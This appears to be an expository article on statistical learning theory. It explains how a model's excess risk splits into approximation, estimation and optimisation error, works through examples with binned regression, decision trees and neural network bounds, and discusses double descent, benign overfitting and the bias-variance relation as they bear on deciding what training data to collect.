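# Estimation error and approximation error: splitting a model's error and deciding what data to collect

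## The two errors and how they add up

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from examples, divides the gap between a trained model's performance and that of the best possible predictor into two parts, estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample, and a different sample would have led to a different model. Approximation error arises because the set of models the learning method can return may not include the best predictor. The distinction matters when deciding what data to collect, because more examples of the same kind can reduce estimation error but not approximation error.

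### The setting

Supervised learning starts from pairs of an input x and a label y. In an example from *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity* (Niyogi and Girosi, 1994), the input is a patient's age, whether she has been through menopause and what radiation treatment she has had. The label is whether her breast cancer recurs within five years.

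The theory assumes that every pair is drawn independently from one probability distribution, and that future patients come from the same distribution. According to *Foundations of Supervised Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on geometric deep learning, these assumptions are a simplification that makes guarantees possible, and many learning methods give useful results without them. The learner has access only to the n pairs in the training sample, not to the distribution itself.

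A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Squared loss, for numerical labels, is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. The *risk* of a predictor f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a new pair, so under zero-one loss it is the probability of a wrong prediction for the next patient. The goal is low risk, but a computer can only calculate the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss over the training sample.

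Bach (2024), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, derives the lowest possible risk by choosing, for each possible x, the prediction with the lowest expected loss given that x. Under zero-one loss this is the most probable label, and under squared loss it is the average label. The resulting rule is the *Bayes predictor*, and its risk is the *Bayes risk*. Suppose that cancer recurs in 30% of the patients who share a certain record. The Bayes predictor predicts no recurrence for all of them and is wrong for 30%. No other method can do better, since nothing in the record distinguishes these patients. The Bayes risk is therefore above zero unless the inputs fully determine the label.

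Infinitely many functions fit any finite sample perfectly, so a learning method restricts its search to a *model class*, such as linear rules, decision trees up to a certain depth or neural networks with a given architecture. The *best-in-class predictor* is the member of the class with the lowest risk. Finding it would require knowing the distribution, so the learner instead looks for the *empirical risk minimiser*, the member with the lowest average loss on the sample.

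### The split

Write b for the Bayes predictor, c for the best-in-class predictor and e for the empirical risk minimiser. The *excess risk* of e is R(e) − R(b). Subtracting R(c) and adding it back gives

R(e) − R(b) = [R(e) − R(c)] + [R(c) − R(b)]

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. R(c) appears once with each sign, so it cancels when the two are added. This step doesn't depend on the loss, so the formula holds for any loss, as Brown and Ali (2024) stress in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. Bias and variance are a different pair of quantities. Neither bracket can be negative, because e belongs to the class and cannot have lower risk than its best member, and no predictor has lower risk than b.

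Approximation error involves only b and c, which depend on the distribution and the model class but not on the sample. If ten hospitals each drew their own sample of patients from the same population and fitted the same model class, they would all have the same approximation error but different estimation errors. More data would bring each hospital's model closer to c. Niyogi and Girosi note that a learner whose class is too poor can only hope to converge to the best hypothesis in that class, however much data it gets.

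Estimation error exists because the learner picks e for performing well on one particular sample. Brown and Ali compare this to multiple hypothesis testing, because with many candidates and little data, some mediocre candidate will look excellent by luck. A class that contains the Bayes predictor can therefore produce a worse model than a smaller class that lacks it. *Estimation versus approximation error*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, describes this result.

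Real problems hide the distribution, so nobody can check this directly on them. Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, a set of lecture slides, gets round the difficulty with an artificial problem. Points fall uniformly on a square. Below the diagonal a point is orange with probability 0.9, above it with probability 0.1, so the Bayes risk is 0.1. The models are decision trees, which cut the square with horizontal and vertical lines and can follow a diagonal only as a staircase. Deeper trees make finer stairs. Rosenberg trained trees of several maximum depths on 1,024 points:

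| Maximum depth | Best-in-class risk | Approximation error | Risk of the trained tree | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.144 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.106 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.162 | 0.061 |

The best possible tree of depth 8 comes within 0.002 of the Bayes risk, but the trained tree of depth 8 does worse than the trained tree of depth 4. The difference between the two trained trees is about twice the uncertainty Rosenberg gives for the depth-8 figure. The difference between depths 4 and 6 is too small to draw a conclusion from.

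### Optimisation error

The last column has the vague name "remainder" because a practical training algorithm need not return the exact empirical risk minimiser. For neural networks, Rosenberg notes, nobody knows how to find it. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave this discrepancy its own term. Let t be the model that training actually returns. Then

R(t) − R(b) = [R(t) − R(e)] + [R(e) − R(c)] + [R(c) − R(b)]

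and the new first bracket is the *optimisation error*.

Bottou and Bousquet observed that empirical risk is only a stand-in for risk, so minimising it very precisely is wasted effort. An engineer can stop once the model is within some tolerance of the minimum. The right tolerance depends on whether the main limit is the number of examples or the computing time. In what Bottou and Bousquet call a "small-scale" problem, the number of examples is the limit, and there is time to reduce the optimisation error to almost nothing. In a "large-scale" problem, computing time is the limit, and a rough pass over many examples can beat a precise fit to fewer. Buying more examples for a large-scale problem therefore achieves nothing by itself, since training could not get through the examples already available.

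Optimisation error can be negative, as Rosenberg points out, because the returned model can have a lower risk than e, even though it cannot have a lower empirical risk. This can happen when e has fitted chance patterns in the sample and training stopped before the returned model fitted them too.

Small numbers make the bookkeeping concrete. Suppose that for the recurrence problem the Bayes risk is 0.05, the best-in-class predictor has risk 0.08, the empirical risk minimiser 0.11 and the returned model 0.12. Then:

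- approximation error = 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03
- estimation error = 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03
- optimisation error = 0.12 − 0.11 = 0.01
- excess risk = 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, the sum of the other three

The model is wrong about 12 patients in 100. Perfect optimisation on the same sample would lower that to 11, and adding unlimited data would lower it to 8. Getting below 8 requires a different model class, and getting below 5 requires different inputs. These are overall error rates, so the differences between them don't mean that three particular patients were misjudged because of too little data and another three because of the model class. The hospital ordinarily wouldn't know most of these figures, because a test on new patients estimates only the current error rate of 0.12.

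### Origins

The decomposition grew out of work in the Soviet Union by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. In 1968 they published a three-page paper on uniform convergence, the conditions under which observed frequencies approach true probabilities for a whole family of events at once. A learner needs uniform convergence because it chooses e after looking at the data, and the ordinary law of large numbers covers only a predictor chosen in advance. Bottou (2013) recounts in *In hindsight* that, in later works including their 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition*, the two separated arguments about learning into three parts: the approximation properties of the model, the estimation properties of the principle for choosing within it, and the computational properties of the algorithm. Brown and Ali credit the 1974 book with the two-term formula. Bottou and Bousquet added the computational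 part to the sum more than thirty years later.

Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, observed that learning theory for neural networks had concentrated on estimation error, while statisticians who fit curves without a fixed formula had long dealt with the total of the two errors. Barron bounded this total for networks with a single hidden layer. One part of the bound falls as the network gains nodes, while the other rises with the number of nodes and falls with the number of observations. Niyogi and Girosi bounded the total error the same year for radial basis function networks, which build a function out of bell-shaped bumps.

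### Three meanings of "generalisation error"

"Generalisation error" has different meanings in these works. Bach gives it as another name for risk. Niyogi and Girosi use it for the squared distance between the learned function and the best possible one, which under squared loss is the excess risk. Elsewhere it often means risk minus empirical risk, the amount by which a model does worse on new data than on its training data. In the MIT lecture slides *Learning bounds for ERM*, Rosasco uses a clearer name for this difference, the *generalisation gap*. If the returned model in the hospital example had an empirical risk of 0.10, its "generalisation error" could be 0.12, 0.07 or 0.02, depending on the definition.

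The other terms are also used inconsistently. Rosasco uses "irreducible error" for the approximation error as defined above, though many writers use it for the Bayes risk. Niyogi and Girosi at one point use "estimation error" for the absolute difference between empirical risk and risk.

Rosasco's slides contain a short argument connecting the generalisation gap to the estimation error. On the sample, e does at least as well as c, because e minimises empirical risk. Since c does not depend on the sample, its average empirical risk equals its risk. The average estimation error of e is therefore no larger than its average generalisation gap. A small average gap means a small average estimation error, at least for a model that minimises empirical risk.

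The gap between training and test error does not measure approximation error. For example, the best tree with a single cut in Rosenberg's square has risk 0.3, while the Bayes risk is 0.1. There are so few ways to place one cut that, with a large sample, training and test error both settle near 0.3. The gap is then close to zero, but the excess risk is about 0.2. A team that monitored only the gap would see no problem and might keep buying data after the model had learned all it could.

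A model can also have a large gap between its empirical risk and its risk but a small excess risk. Suppose a model memorises every noisy label in its training set, so that its empirical risk is zero, and has risk 0.12 on a problem with Bayes risk 0.10. Its gap is 0.12, but its excess risk is only 0.02.

### The first rule for data collection

More data of the same kind shrinks only the estimation error. Rosenberg's trees of depth 8 had risk 0.162 when trained on 1,024 points, 0.146 on 2,048, and 0.121 on 8,192, while the best-in-class risk stayed at 0.102. Eight times the data removed roughly two thirds of the estimation error. For trees of depth 3 the best-in-class risk is 0.150, so even with unlimited data their risk would stay well above that of the depth-8 trees trained on 8,192 points.

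Estimation error usually shrinks with more data, but it is random, and an unlucky batch of new examples can make a particular model worse. How fast it shrinks depends on the model class and the problem. The rule also rests on three assumptions, and real projects break each of them.

*The distribution stays the same.* The new examples must come from the same distribution as the original sample, and the model must be used on data from that distribution too. Records from a second hospital with older patients may help or hurt, but they change the distribution and therefore the definitions of b and c. Deployment data can even include categories that have no labelled examples in the training sample, and that case needs separate treatment.

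*The model class stays the same.* This assumption routinely fails, often for good reasons. Rosenberg advises data scientists to use a bigger class as they get more data, and Barron's analysis ties the number of nodes to the sample size. The class is also narrower than the name of a method suggests. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the method together with its configuration: the regularisation penalty, the tree depth, the network architecture and even the optimiser settings. A team that retunes these every time it buys data is changing the class, so the improvement it measures may come from lower approximation error as well as lower estimation error. To see what the data alone contributed, the team has to retrain once with the old configuration.

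*The inputs stay the same.* The Bayes risk is the lowest risk any predictor can achieve from the recorded inputs, so a new measurement can change it. If the hospital adds a laboratory test to each record, the test may distinguish patients whose records were identical, which can lower the Bayes risk. The Bayes risk cannot rise, because a predictor can ignore the new column. Suppose the test lowers the Bayes risk from 0.05 to 0.02, but the hospital keeps its old model and model class, which do not use the test. The model's risk is still 0.12 and the best in its class is still 0.08, so the approximation error rises from 0.03 to 0.06. The hospital will see no benefit from the test until it adopts a model class that can use the result.

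## How each error changes with more data and a larger model class

More examples shrink the estimation error, and a larger model class shrinks the approximation error. Someone paying for data also needs to know how much the error will shrink. Ten times the data can remove a seventh of the excess risk or nine tenths of it, depending on the size of the class. For modern neural networks, the reduction also depends on how the class is defined.

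### A bound for a finite class

Suppose that the model class H contains a finite number |H| of predictors, or hypotheses, and that the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Write R̂(f) for the empirical risk of f. As before, c is the best-in-class predictor and e the empirical risk minimiser. Bach splits the estimation error into three differences:

R(e) − R(c) = [R(e) − R̂(e)] + [R̂(e) − R̂(c)] + [R̂(c) − R(c)]

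The middle bracket cannot be positive, because e has the lowest empirical risk in the class. If every hypothesis in H has an empirical risk within t of its risk, each outer bracket is at most t, so the estimation error is at most 2t.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, supplies a value for t. For one predictor that somebody fixed before looking at the data, the probability that R̂ and R differ by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The learner picks e after looking at the data, so the guarantee has to cover all of H at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the "union bound"), so the chance that any hypothesis is off by more than t is at most 2|H|·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

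estimation error ≤ 2·sqrt( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, t is 0.023. The chance that a given hypothesis's training error differs from its true error by more than t is at most 1 in 20,000, so the chance that this happens for any of the thousand is at most 1 in 20. With 95% confidence, the estimation error is therefore at most 2t, or 0.046.

Halving this bound takes four times as many examples. Enlarging the class from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises the bound only from 0.046 to 0.059, and about 16,500 examples would bring it back to 0.046. If the larger class includes a hypothesis whose risk is 0.02 below the old best, using it is worthwhile even with the original 10,000 examples, because the bound rises by only 0.013.

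Most model classes are infinite, so ln|H| needs a substitute. Bach's simplest substitute uses a finite grid of predictors, fine enough that every member of the class is close to a grid point. For a class with p parameters, the logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly proportional to p, which gives a bound of order sqrt(p·ln n / n). The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane, and it plays the same role as p even where counting parameters would mislead. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random noise. It is calculated by assigning a random +1 or −1 to each training input, finding the best correlation that any member of the class achieves with these labels, and averaging the result over many draws. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on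 the inputs that actually occur.

All these bounds are usually loose. A thousand cut-offs on the same blood test, spaced very close together, are practically one hypothesis, but the union bound counts them as a thousand. The bounds also have to hold for the worst distribution and for members of the class that training would never return. The estimation error can also fall faster than the square-root rate. Under squared loss it is often proportional to 1/n, so ten times the data removes 90% of it rather than 68%.

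### A worked example

A small regression problem allows an exact comparison of the two errors. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let y equal x plus noise with mean zero and variance 0.25. Under squared error loss, the Bayes predictor is f(x) = x and the Bayes risk is 0.25, the noise variance.

The model cuts the interval into k equal bins and predicts one number in each. Training sets that number to the average y of the examples in the bin.

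The best constant for a bin is its midpoint, so the approximation error is the variance of x within a bin. Within a bin, x is uniform over a width of 1/k. A uniform variable of width w has variance w²/12, so the approximation error is 1/(12k²).

*Estimation error.* Each bin holds about n/k examples. Their labels have a variance of about 0.25 (slightly more, since x also varies within the bin), so their average has a variance of about 0.25 ÷ (n/k). The estimation error is therefore about 0.25k/n.

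| Bins | Examples | Approximation error | Estimation error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.00521 | 0.00100 | 0.00621 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00521 | 0.00010 | 0.00531 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.01000 | 0.01005 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00100 | 0.00105 |

The extra 9,000 examples cut the estimation error of both models by 90%. This removes about 90% of the 40-bin model's excess risk but only about 15% of the 4-bin model's, most of which was approximation error. The 4-bin model has lower error with 1,000 examples, but the 40-bin model has lower error once there are more than about 1,750.

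The best number of bins balances the two errors. Setting the derivative of 1/(12k²) + 0.25k/n to zero gives k = (2n/3)^(1/3), which is 8.7 for 1,000 examples and 18.8 for 10,000. Among whole numbers, 9 and 19 are best:

| Bins | Examples | Approximation error | Estimation error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.00103 | 0.00225 | 0.00328 |
| 19 | 10,000 | 0.00023 | 0.00048 | 0.00071 |

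Going from 4 bins to 9 on the original 1,000 examples removes 47% of the excess risk. The remaining excess risk is lower than 4 bins could achieve with unlimited data. Starting from 9 bins, adding 9,000 examples removes 62% of the excess risk if the number of bins stays the same and 78% if it increases to 19. At the best k, the estimation error is about twice the approximation error.

These percentages refer to excess risk. A test set measures total risk, which includes the 0.25 of noise, and all six models in the tables have a total risk between 0.250 and 0.261. The 4-bin team would see its test error fall from 0.2562 to 0.2553, which is easy to miss.

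The same pattern holds beyond the line y = x. Chen (2025) shows in *Lecture 7*, a set of course notes on nonparametric regression, that under mild conditions the error of binning n examples into k bins has one part of order 1/k² and another of order k/n. The best number of bins then grows like n^(1/3) and the error falls like n^(−2/3), so ten times as much data divides the error by about 4.6. Kernel regression replaces the bins with a weighted average that favours nearby examples. By Chen's formulas, its error for smooth functions falls like n^(−4/5), so ten times as much data divides it by about 6.3. In practice nobody knows the constants in these formulas, and Chen recommends choosing the amount of smoothing by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

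A model's error depends on which functions its class contains as well as on the size of the class. In this example, the class of straight lines has only two parameters and contains the Bayes predictor. Its approximation error is therefore zero, and its estimation error on 1,000 examples is about 0.25 × 2/1,000 = 0.0005, less than a sixth of the excess risk of the best binned model. If the true relationship were a curve, the class of lines would have an approximation error that more data could not remove, and with enough data the best binned model would have a lower excess risk.

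### Barron's bound for neural networks

Bins work badly with many inputs. Ten bins for each of ten inputs make ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty. Other methods have this difficulty too. Barron cites earlier results showing that, for functions with s bounded derivatives and d inputs, the best error rate any method can guarantee is n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With one derivative and one input, this is the n^(−2/3) of the bins. With one derivative and ten inputs, it is n^(−1/6), so ten times the data divides the error by only about 1.5.

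Barron found a different class of functions for which a neural network escapes this slowdown. Take a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m nodes, trained on n examples. Up to constant factors, its expected squared distance from the target function is at most

C²/m + (m·d/n)·ln n

The approximation error is at most C²/m, where m is the number of nodes and C measures how sharply the target function varies. To compute C, one writes the function as a sum of waves, multiplies each wave's size by its frequency, and adds the results, so a function with a lot of fine detail has a large C. Doubling the number of nodes halves this bound.

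The term (m·d/n)·ln n bounds the estimation error. Each of the m nodes has one weight for each of the d inputs and two other parameters, so m·d is roughly the total number of parameters. Apart from the logarithm, the term is roughly the number of parameters per example. The estimation error of the bins was similarly proportional to k/n.

The bound is lowest when the number of nodes, m, is about C·sqrt(n/(d·ln n)), and the total is then of order C·sqrt(d·ln n/n). If we ignore the logarithm, quadrupling the data doubles the best number of nodes and halves the bound. The exponent of n is one half for any number of inputs, d.

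The advantage comes from fitting the nodes to the data. Barron compares the network with methods that fix m building blocks in advance, such as particular polynomials, and fit only their weights. For the worst function with a given C, the error of any such method shrinks no faster than about m^(−2/d). With ten inputs (d = 10), doubling the number of fixed building blocks might lower the error by only 13%, whereas doubling the number of nodes lowers the network's error bound by 50%.

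C can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for many functions that depend only on the distance from a centre, and the bound then grows exponentially too. The bound also assumes that training finds the best fit within set limits on the weights, which nobody can ensure for real networks. It shows how the errors change with more data and a larger network, but its constants are too rough for choosing the size of a particular network.

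### Networks that can fit any training set

Barron considers only networks with fewer parameters than examples, and adds that the best size is typically much smaller still. Many modern networks are *overparameterised*, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples and can fit any labels, including random ones. These networks often predict well, but the classical bounds are too loose to be useful for them. For example, a network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^32,000,000 different functions. With 10,000 examples, the finite-class bound on its estimation error is about 67, even though the loss cannot exceed 1.

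The term "model class" has two meanings. The *nominal class* contains every function that some setting of the parameters would produce. The *effective class* contains only the functions that the training procedure can return, given its starting point, penalties, learning rate and number of passes over the data.

The size of a network's weights can describe its effective class. Rosasco considers networks with one hidden layer whose output weights have absolute values summing to at most γ, with the weights into each node scaled to a fixed length. Their Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times γ/√n. This bound doesn't depend on the number of nodes, so a network with ten million nodes and a small γ can have a better guarantee than one with a hundred nodes and a large γ.

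The same trade-off applies in this description, but with a limit on the size of the weights instead of the number of parameters. For linear predictors whose coefficient vector has length at most D, Bach's bound on the estimation error is proportional to D/√n. Raising D increases this bound but lets the class come closer to the best linear predictor. Once D reaches the length of that predictor's coefficient vector, raising it further brings no benefit. Rosasco adds that, in practice, relaxing the penalty on large weights often doesn't cause the sharp rise in estimation error that one would expect from the bound, and attributes this to the bound being rough.

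Overparameterisation also creates a problem for the definition of estimation error, which refers to *the* empirical risk minimiser. A network that can fit all its training data has a huge number of minimisers, all with zero empirical risk. Their predictions on new data range from good to terrible, so the estimation error has no definite value until we specify which minimiser training returns.

### Double descent

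In the worked example, the excess risk falls and then rises as the number of bins grows. For models that become overparameterised as they grow, test error can rise to a peak near the *interpolation threshold*, where the model is just large enough to fit the training set exactly, and then fall again as the model grows further. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

More data can increase the error even in linear regression without a penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this model one of the cleanest solvable examples. Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1. With fewer than 100 examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, reaches the set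 with the smallest sum of squares if it starts from zero. With n examples, the expected excess risk is 0.25n/(99 − n) + (100 − n)/100 for n ≤ 98, and 25/(n − 101) for n ≥ 102.

| Examples | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 2.60 |
| 110 | 2.78 |
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Every row uses the same model class, which contains the Bayes predictor, so the approximation error is zero throughout and the whole peak is estimation error. Going from 50 examples to 90 more than triples the estimation error. This is an exception to the expectation that more data of the same kind helps. The error is averaged over all possible samples, so an unlucky batch does not explain the increase.

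Noise in the labels causes this. With close to 100 examples, very few sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and those coefficients are often enormous because they have to reproduce the noise in every label. With far fewer examples, many sets fit exactly, and the one with the smallest norm has fairly small coefficients. With far more examples, an exact fit is impossible and the noise averages out.

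In models like this one, a well-chosen penalty on large coefficients removes the peak in test error. If a team's test error triples after it buys 40 examples, adding this penalty and retuning it for each sample size or model size is a better first step than blaming the quality of the new data.

Error falls past the peak for a similar reason when a team adds features to a model and keeps the data fixed. The larger model can reproduce any exact fit from the smaller one by setting the new coefficients to zero, so the shortest exact fit cannot get longer as the model grows. The solution that training returns therefore tends to get simpler as the model class gets larger, at least as measured by the length of its coefficient vector.

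*From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that this does not make bigger models better in general. If the number of inputs in the regression above grows without limit while the sample size and the total strength of the coefficients stay fixed, the excess risk approaches 1, the same as for a model that always predicts zero.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found the pattern with more passes over the training data as well as with larger models. Stopping training at a different point can therefore move a network along the curve, even if the data and architecture stay the same.

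### When an exact fit is harmless

*Benign overfitting* occurs when a model fits every noisy label in its training set exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that this has been proved for linear regression, using the exact fit with the shortest coefficient vector, under explicit conditions on how the inputs vary. Roughly, a few directions in the input space must carry the useful signal, and there must be a very large number of other, weak directions, in which the inputs vary only slightly. The fit can then spread the noise over the weak directions, where it hardly affects a new prediction. Overfitting was harmful in the regression with 100 equally strong inputs because it has no such weak directions.

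Researchers call overfitting *tempered* when it falls between harmless and harmful. The standard example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Suppose that the correct label is obvious from the input, but a random 10% of recorded labels are wrong, so the Bayes risk is 0.10. The nearest-neighbour rule makes an error whenever exactly one of two labels is wrong, the copied one or the new one, so with plentiful data its risk approaches 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. More data doesn't remove the extra 0.08, even though the rule can represent any labelling. Averaging over many neighbours would fix the problem without any new data or measurements, but a team that saw its test error level off at 0.18 might wrongly conclude that its model class was too small.

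### When an exact fit wastes data

Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, constructed a case in which pursuing low training error is itself the obstacle to learning. Each input has one informative coordinate with variance γ and d nuisance coordinates with variance 1. The label is a rescaled copy of the informative coordinate, with no noise. A linear rule that uses only this coordinate can predict the label perfectly, so the nominal class of linear rules has zero approximation error.

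Gradient methods that start from zero cannot find the perfect rule, because their predictor is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every training input contains both signal and nuisance, and in this construction no weighted sum cancels the nuisance while keeping the signal. The effective class is the set of these sums, called the *span* of the training data, and it does not include the perfect rule.

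Suppose there is one training example with label 1, γ is 1,000 and d is 50,000. By Ranade and Sahai's formulas, the predictor that fits the example exactly has a test error of 0.96, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The best predictor in the span has a test error of 0.048, but it predicts about 48.6 on the training example instead of 1. The training input consists mostly of nuisance, so an exact fit gives far too little weight to the informative coordinate. Scaling the predictor up corrects that weight. The nuisance nearly cancels on a new input, but it adds up on the training input because the predictor was built from that same nuisance.

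For γ = 100 and d = 50,000, the exact fit needs 500 examples to reach a test error of about 0.25, while the best predictor in the span needs about 15. Ranade and Sahai prove that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model one example at a time, comes close to the best predictor in the span if the learning rate is large enough. This is an extreme case of negative optimisation error, because the returned model has a much higher empirical risk than the minimiser but a much lower risk.

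The construction is deliberately artificial, with nuisance components exactly perpendicular to one another. A companion paper finds the same effect when training and test inputs come from one normal distribution. It is unknown how often real networks are in this situation. Ranade and Sahai also show that a nonlinear way of combining the examples avoids the need for high training error. Still, the example gives a reason to try a different training procedure before collecting thirty times as much data.

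More data cannot reduce approximation error when the model class is fixed, but the span grows with every new example. In this problem, the test error of the best predictor in the span falls roughly like d/(γ²n) once n is large enough for that predictor to predict well. This is a fall in approximation error if the class is the span, and a fall in estimation error if the class is all linear rules. The excess risk is the same either way. A team training a large network therefore needs to state which class it means before it attributes an error to the class. To predict what new data will do, the team can hold the training procedure fixed and measure how test error changes with sample size, which is also how practitioners obtain the curves they extrapolate.

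## Why bias, variance and ensemble disagreement are not the two errors

Retraining a model on resampled data and measuring how much its predictions vary gives an estimate of the *variance*, which can be larger or smaller than the estimation error. Teams often use this spread to measure estimation error because both depend on which sample was drawn. Similarly, the *bias* can be larger or smaller than the approximation error.

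### The bias-variance decomposition

Imagine drawing a great many training sets of the same size, training a model on each, and averaging the models' predictions at every input x. Brown and Ali call the resulting predictor the *centroid model*. Write g for it, and as before b for the Bayes predictor, c for the best-in-class predictor, e for the empirical risk minimiser and t for the model that training returns. Under squared loss, the average risk of t over all these training sets is

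E[R(t)] = R(b) + E[(b(x) − g(x))²] + E[(t(x) − g(x))²]

The first term is the noise, or Bayes risk. The second is the bias (sometimes called "squared bias"), the distance between the average model and the Bayes predictor. The third is the variance, the scatter of individual models around their average. The best-in-class predictor c does not appear in the formula.

Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the underlying idea to a 1952 work in statistics and credits a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat with bringing the decomposition into machine learning. Geman and colleagues also claimed that a model with low bias must have high variance, and textbooks repeated the claim. Neal trained neural networks of increasing width and found that bias and variance could both fall as width increased. This is consistent with the decomposition, which is an identity and doesn't force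 a trade-off.

### How the two splits fit together

Under squared loss, the bias equals R(g) − R(b) and the variance equals E[R(t)] − R(g). Adding and subtracting R(c) in the first and R(e) in the second gives Brown and Ali's theorem:

bias = [R(c) − R(b)] + [R(g) − R(c)] = approximation error + *estimation bias*

variance = E[R(t) − R(e)] + E[R(e) − R(g)] = optimisation error + *estimation variance*

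The expected estimation error is the sum of the estimation bias and the estimation variance, so part of it counts as bias and part as variance.

The theorem also covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities, if g is a normalised geometric mean of the predicted probabilities instead of an ordinary average. For zero-one loss, which has no decomposition of this form, Brown and Ali take g to be the majority vote and work directly with the differences in risk.

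Estimation bias can be negative, because an average of models can fall outside the model class. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, decision trees with a single cut. One stump predicts 6.1 below x = 1.6 and 9 above it. Another predicts 7 below x = 2.1 and 9.8 above it. Their average has three levels, 6.55, 8 and 9.4, which no single stump can produce. It also fits the data better than any stump.

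For the line y = x from the previous section, the best stump cuts the interval [0, 1] in the middle. Suppose that training instead returns a stump with a cut at 1/3 for half of all training sets and at 2/3 for the other half, and that each stump predicts the midpoint of each piece. The average of the two stumps has three steps and follows the line more closely than the best single stump.

Estimation bias can also be positive. In the earlier regression with 100 equally strong inputs, the class contains the Bayes predictor. But with 50 examples, the shortest exact fit recovers on average only half of each true coefficient, because 50 examples span only half of the 100 directions. The average model therefore differs from the Bayes predictor, and all of this bias is estimation bias.

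| Problem | Approximation error | Bias | Estimation error | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps on a line | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 100 inputs, 50 examples | 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

For the stumps, the variance is twice the estimation error. For the regression, it is only two thirds of it.

Brown and Ali prove that estimation bias cannot be negative under squared loss if the model class contains every average of its members. Linear models satisfy this condition, but trees with learned cuts don't. When estimation bias is negative, the estimation variance must be at least large enough to offset it, because the total estimation error cannot be negative.

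The two splits coincide for ordinary least squares. The method computes the exact minimiser, so the optimisation error is zero. Its coefficients average to the best-in-class coefficients, so g equals c and the estimation bias is zero. Bias therefore equals approximation error, and variance equals expected estimation error. The splits also coincide for the binned models of the previous section, because averaging the labels in fixed bins is a form of least squares. This result requires more examples than input variables, and it is only approximate in small samples if a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship at randomly drawn inputs.

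This special case may partly explain why many writers treat the two splits as one. Brown and Ali collected about twenty papers, theses and teaching materials that equate the two or blur the distinction between them, including Barron's 1994 paper on neural networks.

### When bias reaches zero but approximation error does not

Brown and Ali tested the theorem on an artificial problem in which the label is x + 5·sin(2x) plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. They drew 1,000 training sets of 100 points each and fitted regression trees of increasing depth. Beyond depth 6, the approximation error was still positive, but a negative estimation bias cancelled it. The bias was therefore practically zero, which would normally suggest that the trees were flexible enough. Nearest-neighbour regression gave similar results.

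Brown and Ali define the model class narrowly, as the 1,000 trees they trained on noisy data. Their best-in-class tree is the best of these, but a tree of the same depth with ideally placed cuts could do better. The approximation error they measure is therefore that of the effective class described in the previous section, and it overstates the approximation error of trees of that depth in general. The stumps are a clearer example, because no choice of cut makes one stump as good as the average.

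### Ensemble disagreement as a guide to where data is needed

Few teams can collect many fresh training sets, so they often use a *deep ensemble* instead, which is a group of networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seeds set the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *active learning*, a team labels the examples its current model is most uncertain about, and it can use ensemble disagreement to choose them.

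This practice depends on distinguishing *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome itself, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance about the best predictor. For regression, each network in the ensemble outputs a mean and a variance. The standard method, described in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), estimates the aleatoric part as the average of the predicted variances and the epistemic part as the variance of the predicted means. If three networks predict means of 10, 12 and 14 minutes for a taxi ride, each with a variance of 9, the aleatoric estimate is 9 and the epistemic estimate is about 2.7.

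Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Their "model uncertainty" concerns the difference between c and b, so it corresponds to approximation error. Their "approximation uncertainty" concerns the difference between e and c, so despite its name it corresponds to estimation error. They note that learning methods normally ignore model uncertainty. Measuring it would require judging which of many possible model classes is the right one, which they consider infeasible in practice. For very flexible methods such as neural networks, they think it safe to assume that the class contains a predictor close to b.

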